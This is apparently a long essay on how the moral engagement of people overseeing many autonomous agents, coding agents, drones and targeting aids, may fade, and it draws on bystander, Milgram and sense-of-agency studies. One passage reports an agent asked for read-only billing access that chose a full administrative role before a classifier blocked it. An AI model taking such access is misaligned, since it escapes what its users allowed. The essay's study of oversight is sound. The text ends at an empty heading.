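# How moral engagement changes when one person oversees many autonomous agents

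## What overseeing many agents involves, and what counts as real scrutiny

An overseer is a person who must approve, monitor or stop what autonomous systems do. Examples include drone crews, officers who sign off on targets proposed by software, remote staff who help driverless taxis out of trouble, and programmers whose software agents write and run code for them. Many of these people oversee several systems at once, and a few oversee hundreds. Some of the systems' actions can hurt people. It is an open question whether an overseer still weighs the harm in each action, feels answerable for it and refuses when they should, or whether approving becomes a mere procedure. Any answer depends on what the job involves and what counts as doing it properly.

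### One person, many agents

A programmer who uses Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can soon have a dozen agents at work by typing one task after another. *Agent view*, Anthropic's manual for the screen that lists them, describes one row for each agent she starts, but none for agents that those agents start. Agents that need her appear near the top. Each row shows the agent's name, its age and a single line in which a small language model summarizes what the agent is doing or needs to know. If an agent stops to ask a question, she can answer from a small panel without reading the rest of the conversation, but if it needs permission to run a command, she has to open the session. When she is busy elsewhere in the program, a counter shows how many agents are waiting, with "99+" for any number above 99.

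Anthropic's launch post, *Agent view in Claude Code*, says that before this screen existed, developers who ran agents in parallel had to keep "an overloaded mental ledger" of what to tackle next. The number of agents one person runs has since grown quickly, at least among the heaviest users. In January, InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026) described Boris Cherny, who created the tool, running five sessions on his laptop and another five to ten on the web. In June he told a conference that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning and that on some days the figure reached tens of thousands, as reported by Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he...*. Other agents prompt most of them. Cherny is selling the product and is not a typical user, so his figures show the extreme of the practice.

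A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person steps in. The terms are familiar from the debate about weapons, where Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to separate robots that fire only on a human command from robots that fire under an operator who can override them. The terms are looser than these definitions suggest. In the Pentagon's usage, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This includes missiles that guide themselves after launch. Software developers use "in the loop" even more broadly, and the definition in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) includes people who give feedback or label data. The label alone therefore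 doesn't show how much judgment a person exercises. Human Rights Watch had already recognized this in 2012, and counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was minimal enough.

Claude Code used to ask the user before most actions. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans send each action to a classifier, a program that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In these sessions, Claude Code contacts the user only when it gets stuck or needs approval. Experienced users had already begun to approve fewer actions one by one and to interrupt more often when something looked odd, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

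Suppose each agent stops ten times an hour to ask for approval. Twelve agents then produce 120 requests, which leaves thirty seconds for each if the overseer does nothing else. With three hundred agents, each request gets 1.2 seconds. Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise before some must wait or go unattended. Greater diligence can't raise that number much while every action needs approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, and recommends human decisions at chosen points, based on how risky and reversible the action is.

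A person overseeing one agent judges its actions, but a person overseeing many mostly decides which agents to check, how long to spend on each, and what to leave running. Harm may come from an agent she never checked. What she can judge also depends on the stage at which she is asked to approve something. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a command.

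### Moral engagement and its measures

Moral engagement here has three parts: attending to who may be harmed, feeling responsible for the outcome, and being ready to refuse. Theories differ on how each part changes as the number of machines grows. The changes could come from diffusion of responsibility (feeling less duty to act when others could act too) or moral distance (being less aware of the people affected as individuals). Each part needs its own measure, and some of these measures are better than others.

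Attention is the easiest to record. Logs show which requests a person opened and for how long, and laboratory studies can also track eye movements. But someone may look at a request for a long time because they are worried about the people it affects or because a file name confuses them. To measure felt responsibility, researchers have to ask people about it, usually in a questionnaire after the event, when respondents know how things turned out and what a decent person is supposed to answer.

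Refusals are firmer evidence of scrutiny, but counting them is nearly useless on its own. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and most of those commands are probably harmless. One would expect a low refusal rate from a careless reviewer, but also from a careful one with little to refuse. An organization can distinguish the two by planting bad cases among the real ones and seeing who stops them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this, along with recording how much time reviewers spend and how often they override the system. A planted case shows whether a reviewer noticed the problem, but not whether she noticed because somebody would have been hurt.

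One experiment tried to measure several of these things together. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research institute TNO, had 21 people without medical training play a hospital physician in a pandemic. Each had to send sixteen patients to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or home. They did this first alone, then with an agent that gave advice, one that took some of the patients, and one that followed prior instructions and sorted all the patients by itself. The researchers asked participants how much control they felt they had and about their "moral load", for instance whether they had made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life. A medical expert judged which decisions fitted the ethical guidelines, and the researchers compared the decisions with what each participant had earlier said about the weight of age, gender, marital status and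 profession.

Moral load was lowest when the agent decided alone. That might reflect relief or disengagement, and the ratings don't show which. The other measures have a similar weakness, which Van den Bosch and colleagues partly acknowledge. A team can follow the guidelines by coincidence, without any human control. Fit with personal values is an even less reliable sign of engagement, because the agent that worked alone had a model of the participant's values, so its decisions could match them without her deciding anything. The experiment varied who made the decisions but always used a single agent, so it cannot show the effect of adding more.

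### What an approval needs

In moral scrutiny, the overseer has enough information and time to judge whether an action is right, makes that judgment, and has the power to refuse. In ritual approval, the overseer completes the procedure but would have approved whatever the case contained. The two can look the same to an observer, because in both the overseer receives a prompt, pauses and approves.

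An approval counts as real scrutiny only if the reviewer knows the case. The programmer who reads a one-line summary knows only another model's interpretation of her agent's work, which may be enough to approve a spelling fix but not a change to a payment system. She also needs time, which runs out quickly, as the arithmetic above shows. She needs the power to refuse, and a reviewer whose manager counts every refusal as a delay has little of it, even with a "No" button. Finally, her refusal must change what happens. If an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

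These requirements overlap with a stricter list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which holds that oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes causal power as the ability to influence the system in ways that matter to one's goals, and epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the situation, the possible interventions and their consequences. Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the task, and fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. By this standard, an employer can supply the screen, the hours and the authority, but oversight will still be ineffective if the overseer wants only to clear the queue.

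Taking away the power to refuse also seems to affect how people feel. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than overseers who had one. Their reaction is reasonable, but the law may still hold them liable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could realistically have prevented.

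### Meaningful human control, and one hurried approval

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) contains the fullest philosophical account of what ritual oversight lacks. Campaigners and governments had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but had not settled what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence what matters. They then draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it is their own and responds to reasons. A process responds to reasons if, given a strong reason against the action, it would in a good range of cases have led to something else. Santoni de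 Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to people and machines taken together.

The first becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They take the counterfactual test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. To pass, the system would have to detect children and hold back if there were any at the target, and not report any if there were none. Getting the right answer in the actual case is not enough. Their example is an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

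The second becomes the tracing condition. At least one person who helps design or use the system must understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody is in control of the weapon, because each person meets only half of the condition.

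The programmer is on her fortieth prompt of the morning. An agent asks to delete a folder of old test records, and she opens the session, glances at the command and approves it within two seconds. The folder does contain old test records, and no harm follows. Tracking depends on what she would have done if the command had pointed at live customer records. If she would have approved that too, her approval was like the wolf classifier's output, correct but with no relevant basis. That fault makes an approval a ritual, and inspecting the single harmless case can't reveal it. Detecting it requires knowing how she responds when the case changes, which is the reason for planting bad requests.

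Tracing gives a less certain result. She started the agent and knows that colleagues would blame her for lost data, but she may not understand what the agent can do. She may assume that a filter would have caught anything serious, while the people who built the filter may assume that users read the serious requests. Anthropic tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but this helps only if users know of the advice and follow it.

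For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, meaningful human control belongs to the whole system, and the reasons that the system tracks may be those of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's. They also reject the view that someone must make a fresh decision just before every attack. So if a good filter stood behind the programmer, the deletion might have been under meaningful human control even though her own approval was empty. One could accept their whole theory and conclude that the approval prompt should be removed, but one could not claim that her click provided the control. Control also doesn't make an action right. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has plenty of control over the attack.

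Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, is less worried that responsibility will vanish. He argues that self-driving cars and military robots act in collaboration with people who start, supervise and manage them, rather than independently, so there are usually people to hold responsible. That seems right about who is answerable, but those people may not feel answerable. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, commanders who do not see a machine's actions as their own may lack control over it, however strict their legal duty.

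### Catching errors and caring about them

Catching errors and being morally engaged can each occur without the other. In a test by Anthropic, the classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands. That is a high catch rate (the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops), but no overseer was thinking about anybody's welfare when the classifier blocked them. The engineers who decided what it should block presumably did think about welfare months earlier, but their moral engagement doesn't count as the overseer's.

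An overseer can also be morally engaged and still miss the danger. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked it. Suppose a conscientious manager had seen only the plan. She might have thought hard about who could misuse the data, felt responsible for the answer and been ready to refuse. She would still have approved the plan, because read-only access is what a careful person would want and the plan did not show which role the agent would use.

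Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can lead overseers to miss errors even when the detail is on the screen and they care a great deal about the outcome. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that the EU's AI Act expects overseers to stay alert to this bias. Automation bias is a failure of checking, whereas moral injury involves the conscience. It is lasting guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something one believes is wrong. Someone who suffers it took the event seriously, at the time or afterwards, but may not have caught any errors. A count of missed errors therefore can't show whether an overseer's conscience has dulled, because the cause may be a poor display.

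## Why engagement might fall, or rise, as machines are added

We need some idea of what might dull an overseer's conscience to tell whether it has dulled or the display is just poor. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several causes, most of them long before anyone ran many software agents at once. Their theories are about strangers in an emergency, subordinates under orders and soldiers far from their targets, so they may not apply to an overseer even where the original findings are sound.

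### Other bystanders

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had New York students discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room. One speaker, who had mentioned being prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The other voices were all recordings, and the experimenters varied their number. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the voice cut off. The figure was 62% for those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% for those who believed four others were. The drop is large, though the groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students).

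Darley and Latané explain it by diffusion of responsibility. Several listeners share the duty to act and the blame for not acting, and each can assume that someone else has already gone for help. Many of the students who didn't go for help had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still torn about what to do. So diffusion can stop a person from acting even when she is still concerned. She may also not notice its effect. The students said that the other listeners had made no difference to their behavior, and an overseer who says that the safety filter doesn't affect her own checking may be just as wrong.

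The recordings suggest that machines could take the place of the other listeners, because the students only had to believe that somebody else was there. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) says a computer likely becomes another member of the group to whom people hand off responsibility, but that this needs much more study.

But most of the agents an overseer adds don't monitor anything. A dozen agents fixing bugs in different programs are more like people who might have a seizure than bystanders who might hear one. Diffusion of responsibility should therefore depend on the number of machines that seem to be checking, such as filters and reviewing agents. If a machine reviewer joins and the workload stays the same, the overseer should stop fewer planted bad cases. If more working agents join and she gets enough extra time to deal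 with them, she should stop the same share of bad cases as before.

A drop in checking could also be sensible. When a filter stops nine in ten dangerous commands, an overseer may do more good by looking elsewhere. To distinguish a sensible drop from a loss of engagement, an experimenter could tell her that the filter does not cover a certain kind of request, and see whether she still checks those requests less.

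If each of *n* listeners independently helps with probability *P*, the victim's chance of getting help from at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Darley and Latané used this formula to estimate how a victim would fare in real groups. Using their response rates by the end of the seizure, the chance is about 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra listeners almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance, but help came later. The victim had about a 50% chance of getting help within 45 seconds with one listener, and no chance with five. A machine that only seems to be a reviewer would make the person more reluctant without adding any chance of help. With four such machines and one person, the victim's chance would be only 31%, the rate at which each person helped in a group of five listeners.

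### Someone else's decision

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) starts from the idea that people mostly avoid cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it. He lists ways they switch off that self-condemnation, including diffusion and displacement of responsibility. In displacement, a person sees her actions as coming from an authority and so does not feel responsible for the results. She may still be conscientious, because Bandura distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. He observes that the most useful functionaries have a strong sense of the first and none of the second. An overseer like that would clear her queue on time and keep an excellent log, but would not feel accountable for what her agents did.

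The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. His *The Perils of Obedience* describes how an experimenter told a volunteer to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the first experiment, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts. In a later variation, the volunteer only read out the word test while another person worked the switch, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. They said that the responsibility belonged to the man who pulled the switch.

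*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants. Obedience was 93% in the version with the assistant and 41% in the others combined, and the gap remained after adjustment for the other ways the versions varied. But the 93% figure comes from a single group of 40 people. Haslam and colleagues also point out that many participants doubted the setup and that the experimenter often departed from his script. Obedience seems to have persisted since Milgram's time, at least at lower voltages. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people in the examiner's role pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts.

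An overseer on the loop is in much the same position as Milgram's assistant, because the machine triggers the action, whereas in the loop she triggers it herself. If she displaces responsibility, she should refuse fewer of the same bad cases on the loop than in it, and feel less responsible for those that go through. Inertia would also reduce refusals, so researchers have to ask her whom she holds responsible.

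Displacement of responsibility may not depend on the number of machines, since one is enough if the overseer treats it as an authority. More machines might matter if their agreement influenced her, but agreement had little effect in Milgram's experiments. When two fellow "teachers" pressed the volunteer to obey, 29 of 40 volunteers gave the maximum shock, and Haslam and colleagues found that the effect of such pressure fell just short of statistical significance. Dissent had a much larger effect. When the two colleagues refused to go on, only 4 of 40 volunteers gave the maximum shock. If people react similarly to software agents, an overseer whose agents openly disagree might be more willing to refuse than one with a single confident agent.

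Adding machines could also lower engagement by making approvals routine. Bandura argues that once a task becomes routine, people stop thinking about whether it is right and focus on doing it efficiently. He cites a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. At first the guard thought about it when he got home, but in the end "it was just another job". An overseer with more machines gives more approvals a day, so she might reach that state sooner. If so, her engagement should depend on how many approvals she has already given, and a veteran with one agent should be less engaged than a newcomer with twenty.

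### Distance, screens and numbers

Coeckelbergh's argument in *Drones, information technology, and distance* (2013) begins with what a fighter knows. Aristotle held that people are responsible for an act only if they were not forced into it and knew what they were doing. A fighter at close quarters sees his opponent's face and fear, and that knowledge makes killing hard. A drone operator may see only a dot on a screen that other people have already labeled a target. On this view, the technology both hides the victim and changes what the operator thinks he is looking at. Royakkers and van Est went further in *The Cubicle Warrior* (2010), arguing that the whole system leads operators to dehumanize the enemy to the point where one can no longer reasonably hold the operators responsible for their decisions.

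Coeckelbergh then revises his own argument. Drone crews spend most of their time watching, sometimes following one person for days or months through cameras that can show faces. They see him with his children and begin to imagine his life, and after a strike they may watch people carry out the dead while women weep. Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging" and thinks it makes killing harder. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* makes the similar point that some operators are highly engaged morally and may risk moral injury as a result. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that his evidence, which comes from press interviews, is thin, and that the empathy doesn't seem to stop operators from killing.

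Drone operators' physical distance from their targets also varies more than the theory assumes. France stations its drone pilots in the theater of operations. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), based on long contact with French crews, rejects the idea that operators are always far from their targets. If physical distance itself mattered, crews who live near the fighting should be more reluctant to strike than crews who use the same cameras on another continent.

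Milgram's results give some reason to doubt that a screen can substitute for physical presence. In the data that Haslam and colleagues compiled, 65% of participants gave the maximum shock when the learner was silent in the next room, and the figure was only slightly lower, at 63%, when they could hear him scream. It fell to 40% when he sat in the same room, and to 30% when they had to hold his hand to the shock plate. Watching someone through a camera feed may be more like hearing him through a wall than being in the room with him. But the participants heard a stranger for less than an hour, while a drone crew may watch a man for weeks.

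Coeckelbergh wrote about aircraft under continuous human control and does not discuss one person overseeing many of them. But if watching people for a long time restores empathy, dividing that time should remove the benefit. Someone who follows one household for a week may come to know it in a way that someone glancing between twelve feeds would not. So overseers at the same distance from their targets should refuse less often when they split the same hours among more people. If they refuse just as often, either long watching has no effect on refusal or brief glances are enough.

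A programmer usually can't watch the people her agents might hurt. They appear to her as rows in a database, if at all. Cummings's idea of a moral buffer fits this case better. A moral buffer is an extra layer, such as an interface or an automated recommendation, that lets people distance themselves from what they are doing. Her example is APACHE, a statistical tool that hospitals used to help judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it to inform doctors, but Cummings feared that overworked staff would come to treat its output as the default and could then tell themselves that the computer had decided to turn off life support. She also objected to a missile-planning program that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She did not test either concern. I think the default is more worrying than the dog because it changes who appears to decide.

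This kind of moral buffer should grow with the number of machines, because a person overseeing many agents can only keep up by reading summaries. To test this, two groups could be given equal time to judge the same action, one from the full record and the other from a one-line recommendation. If both groups feel equally responsible and refuse equally often, the summary is not acting as a moral buffer.

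Larger numbers of victims may weaken concern even without a screen. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues reported in *Compassion Fade* (2014) that people felt most for, and gave most to, a single child in need, and that both feelings and donations began to decline with two children. This loss of feeling as victims multiply is called compassion fade. But adding machines does not necessarily add victims. A hundred agents tidying test files may endanger nobody, while one agent with access to a payroll can hurt thousands. Giving to charity also differs from refusing to cause harm. The theory applies to an overseer only when more machines put more people at risk. It then implies that she will feel less for each person, however much time she has.

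### The only one who can be blamed

Darley and Latané's reasoning also supports the opposite prediction. They wrote that when there is only one bystander, any help must come from him and all the pressure to act falls on him. Nobody can punish a software agent in a way that matters to it, and it has no career to lose. If an overseer sees her agents that way, she is the only bystander on a team of one person and fifty agents. Each new agent then gives her more to answer for without giving her anyone to share the responsibility with, so her sense of responsibility should rise, or at least hold steady.

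It is less clear whether people do see machines that way. Cummings cites interviews in which Friedman and Millett asked 29 computer science students about computer errors. The students tended to hold the computer at least partly responsible, even though they knew what a computer was. But someone can fault a machine for causing an error and still think that only a person should answer for it, so experiments on responsibility shared with AI have to distinguish those two judgments.

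Other people may blame the overseer regardless of how she feels. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares her position to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The designers had not included a direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Their mistake made the accident much worse, but managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the clogged filters that started it. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly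 on human error in a front-page headline. Elish sees the same danger for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Adding machines should widen the gap Elish describes between blame and control. An overseer with a hundred agents can take the blame for any of them, but she has less control over each than she would over a single agent. Fear of blame might make her more careful. In a flight-simulator study that Cummings cites, people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from automation bias. But with a hundred agents, she may not have time to be careful, and the safest course for her may be to refuse anything unfamiliar. Her refusal count would then rise even though she was giving no more thought to who might be hurt. Planted harmless cases would reveal this, because she would refuse those too.

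### Whether less feeling means fewer wrongs

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that losing feeling can be good in war. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and the wish for revenge, which robots don't have. A robot also doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target. Arkin's argument is about robots, but part of it applies to a person who supervises them from a safe room, because nobody is shooting at her and she hasn't recently lost a friend in the fighting.

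Distance removes other feelings as well. Human Rights Watch replied in 2012 that emotion is also one of the best protections civilians have. In Bandura's account of the My Lai massacre, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw soldiers killing Vietnamese villagers. He decided to act when he saw a frightened woman holding a baby while another child clung to her. He put his helicopter in the line of fire, told his gunner to shoot at the Americans if they attacked the villagers, and had the survivors flown out. He later mentioned that he had a son about the same age as a boy they rescued. An overseer who saw My Lai only as a row of status lines would not have felt the soldiers' rage, but would not have seen the woman and children who moved Thompson to act either.

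Milgram's results raise a different difficulty for Arkin. Volunteers who could choose the shock level averaged less than 60 volts, so anger was not driving them. Those who went to 450 volts did so because somebody told them to. Calm would not have helped the learner, and some of the most obedient volunteers were very calm. Coeckelbergh suggests that cameras could give remote operators some of the missing empathy, but the operators would need time to watch.

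Arkin could still be right that machines would commit fewer wrongs, since a well-designed machine might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, even if its overseer felt nothing. That would be a reason to rely less on the overseer's engagement, but it wouldn't be evidence that she is engaged.

### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Prediction as machines are added | Result that would count against it |
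|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | The overseer acts less when more machines seem to be checking | Adding a machine reviewer changes nothing |
| Displacement of responsibility | She refuses less and feels less responsible when the machine acts by default; numbers matter little | She feels equally responsible in the loop and on it |
| Routine | Engagement falls with the approvals already given | Veterans are as engaged as newcomers |
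| Moral distance | She refuses less as she spends less time watching each person | Refusals stay level when she divides her watching |
| Moral buffer | Summaries weaken felt responsibility | Full records and summaries produce the same judgments |
| Compassion fade | Concern for each person falls as more people are at risk | Concern stays level, given enough time |
| Sole responsibility | Felt responsibility holds steady or rises | It falls even when she thinks machines cannot bear blame |
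| Moral crumple zone | Others blame her as much while her control shrinks | Blame shrinks along with her control |
| Arkin's argument | Calmer decisions lead to fewer wrongs | Calm overseers approve as many wrongful actions as frightened ones |

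## Laboratory experiments on how responsible people feel

An overseer who displaces responsibility should feel less responsible once a machine shares her work, while one who thinks only she can be blamed should feel at least as responsible as before. Psychologists have tested these predictions by having people work with a machine and measuring how responsible they feel. Some found a drop and others a rise. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured, when they measured it and what they compared it with.

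### Asking people and timing them

To measure how responsible people feel, researchers ask participants after the task to rate how much they caused the outcome or how responsible they feel for it. Hindsight and the wish to look decent can influence these ratings, so psychologists have also looked for a measure that participants can't easily adjust.

The most common measure relies on a small illusion about time. People who press a key and then hear a tone tend to underestimate the time between the two. If the tone comes 500 milliseconds after the press, for example, someone might estimate 380, an underestimate of 120 milliseconds. Patrick Haggard and colleagues described this effect in 2002 and called it intentional binding, because the gap seemed to shrink when people moved on purpose and to stretch when they moved involuntarily. Researchers treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger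 sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome by one's own action. Few participants would guess that their time estimates are related to responsibility.

The two measures can disagree, possibly because they capture different things. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) distinguishes the feeling of agency, which arises without reflection as a person acts, from the judgement of agency, which she forms afterwards. The judgement can take account of facts that the feeling does not, such as who gave the order and whether she had a choice. Someone who presses a button because her boss told her to may feel that the press was her own act and still conclude that her boss is responsible.

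Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, tested whether people who show more binding also report more agency. Participants either triggered tones with a key or listened while a computer triggered them. Binding appeared, as expected, but it did not correlate with reported agency or with another indirect measure, which uses people's tendency to perceive sounds they make themselves as weaker. *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* (Ma, Hommel and Chen, 2019) describes later experiments with a virtual hand that reversed one type of measure, explicit or implicit, without reversing the other.

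Some psychologists doubt that binding has anything to do with intention. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* used virtual reality to match what people saw and when they saw it, and found equally strong binding whether or not anyone had acted on purpose. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence in favour of the existence of ‘intentional’ binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events that were about equally predictable, and found no sign that intention made a difference. If these critics are right, binding shows that a person links two events as cause and effect, but not that she sees herself as the cause. Even if they are wrong, binding is weak evidence about conscience, because someone could feel strongly that she had pressed a key and still not consider who might be hurt.

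### Pressing the button on an autopilot's decision

The first experiment to use binding to study automation took place in a flight simulator. For *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues recruited thirteen people at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, and had them watch a plane follow its route. Whenever another aircraft got in the way, the plane needed a new heading. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, dialed it in and pressed a button to engage it. At the next level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, the computer also dialed it in, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer did everything while the participant watched.

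After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the maneuver had worked, and participants estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they also rated how strongly they had caused the maneuver, from 0 to 3. Each increase in automation made the delays seem longer and lowered the ratings.

The third level is the most relevant to an overseer, because pressing the key amounts to approving a machine's proposal. The participant pressed the same key, with the same effect, as someone who had picked the heading herself, but she felt less like the cause. A system can therefore keep a person in the loop and still weaken her sense of having caused the outcome.

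The experiment has several weaknesses besides its size. At the highest level of automation, participants timed the delay from a green light instead of their own keypress, so their estimates aren't fully comparable with those at the other levels. At the shortest delay, automation did not reliably change the estimates. Berberian and colleagues emphasize the close match between binding and ratings, an average within-person correlation of −0.84, but they calculated it across only four levels of automation. Any two quantities that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly over four points, even if otherwise unrelated. The ratings may also simply have been accurate, since participants who only watched did not cause the maneuver. The task also involved no moral question.

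Didion and colleagues studied something closer to running software agents, where a person mostly gives instructions and leaves the rest to the agents. In their second experiment, 47 people played an online game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others she pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. In every round, a synthetic voice announced the direction before the ghost moved.

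Players showed binding between their keypress and the voice but none between the voice and the ghost's movement, whichever key they had pressed. In an earlier version with 35 people and a plain moving square, agency faded similarly along the chain of events. Didion and colleagues conclude that people have an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response to an instruction, but not over what the response leads to. That conclusion is shaky because the second gap began with the computer's act, not the player's, so there was little reason to expect much binding there.

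The ratings are more informative. Players mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they had not when they had pressed the space bar for a random move. This held even when the random move won points, so they were not just taking credit for success. They said they had caused a result when they had asked for that specific result, as a programmer does when she tells an agent to delete a named folder. If she tells it to "free up some disk space" and it deletes the folder, she is more like a player who pressed the space bar, though her request still shapes the result.

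### Cadets with a targeting aid

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), by Adriana Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, applied these measures to decisions about killing. Its participants were 31 third- and fourth-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy who had studied the law of armed conflict. Playing drone operators, they each saw a grid that represented a radar display. A hundred gray squares each stood for a group of ten allied soldiers, and in two-thirds of the trials a white square stood for an enemy. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill allies within five squares, with a probability that fell from 50% for those right beside the enemy to 10% for those five squares away.

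The researchers called a trial moral when allies were at risk. With twenty allies at a 30% risk, an attack would lead to six deaths on average and holding fire would lead to five. With ten allies at the same risk, an attack would lead to only three. In one block of trials, the cadets' only aid was a marked area around the enemy. In another block, a colored scale also showed the risk to allies, and in a third, the computer recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever had the lower expected losses. After each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

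The cadets' average responsibility rating was 84 with the least help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but both were reliably lower than the first. This pattern is consistent with displacement of responsibility. Still, 59 is well above the middle of the scale, so the cadets still felt mostly responsible even with the recommendation.

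Their behavior changed much less than their ratings. They took about 4.6 seconds over moral trials, compared with 2.3 seconds when they could attack without risk to allies. The computer's help did not reliably shorten the moral decisions or change how often they attacked. They made the choice with the lowest expected losses in 94% of all trials with the least help and 96% with the recommendation, a difference too small to rule out chance. Cadets could apparently feel less responsible and still take as much time over a decision that might kill their own side, so a drop in stated responsibility isn't enough to show that scrutiny has become a formality.

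But the recommendations were always sensible by the task's arithmetic, so the experiment couldn't show whether the cadets would have resisted bad ones. The group's next study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), comes closer to testing that. Cadets played a similar game without an AI, with an aggressive one and with a conservative one. In the moral trials, their decisions shifted with the AI's input. They also felt less responsible with either AI than with none. These results are more worrying than the first study's, because two AIs with opposite leanings can't both have been giving the best advice, yet each influenced what cadets did to people on the screen.

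The two studies gave contradictory results for binding. In the first, the computer's help made no difference to binding, which was weaker in moral trials (119 milliseconds) than in the others (about 146). Salatino and colleagues had expected the reverse, and the 2025 study found it, with a stronger implicit sense of agency in moral trials. The 2025 cadets also admitted to less responsibility when they worked with an AI than when they worked without one. These findings come from different comparisons, so they could easily both be true, but they don't show that the same condition raised agency and lowered responsibility.

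In the first study, the timed gap ran from the cadet's confirming keypress to a tone that sounded whether or not she attacked, so binding to that tone is a poor measure of a sense of having killed someone. Binding may also not work as a measure when the partner is a machine. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that binding followed felt agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. Stated responsibility fell in both cadet studies, and this result deserves more trust than either result on binding.

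### One option or several

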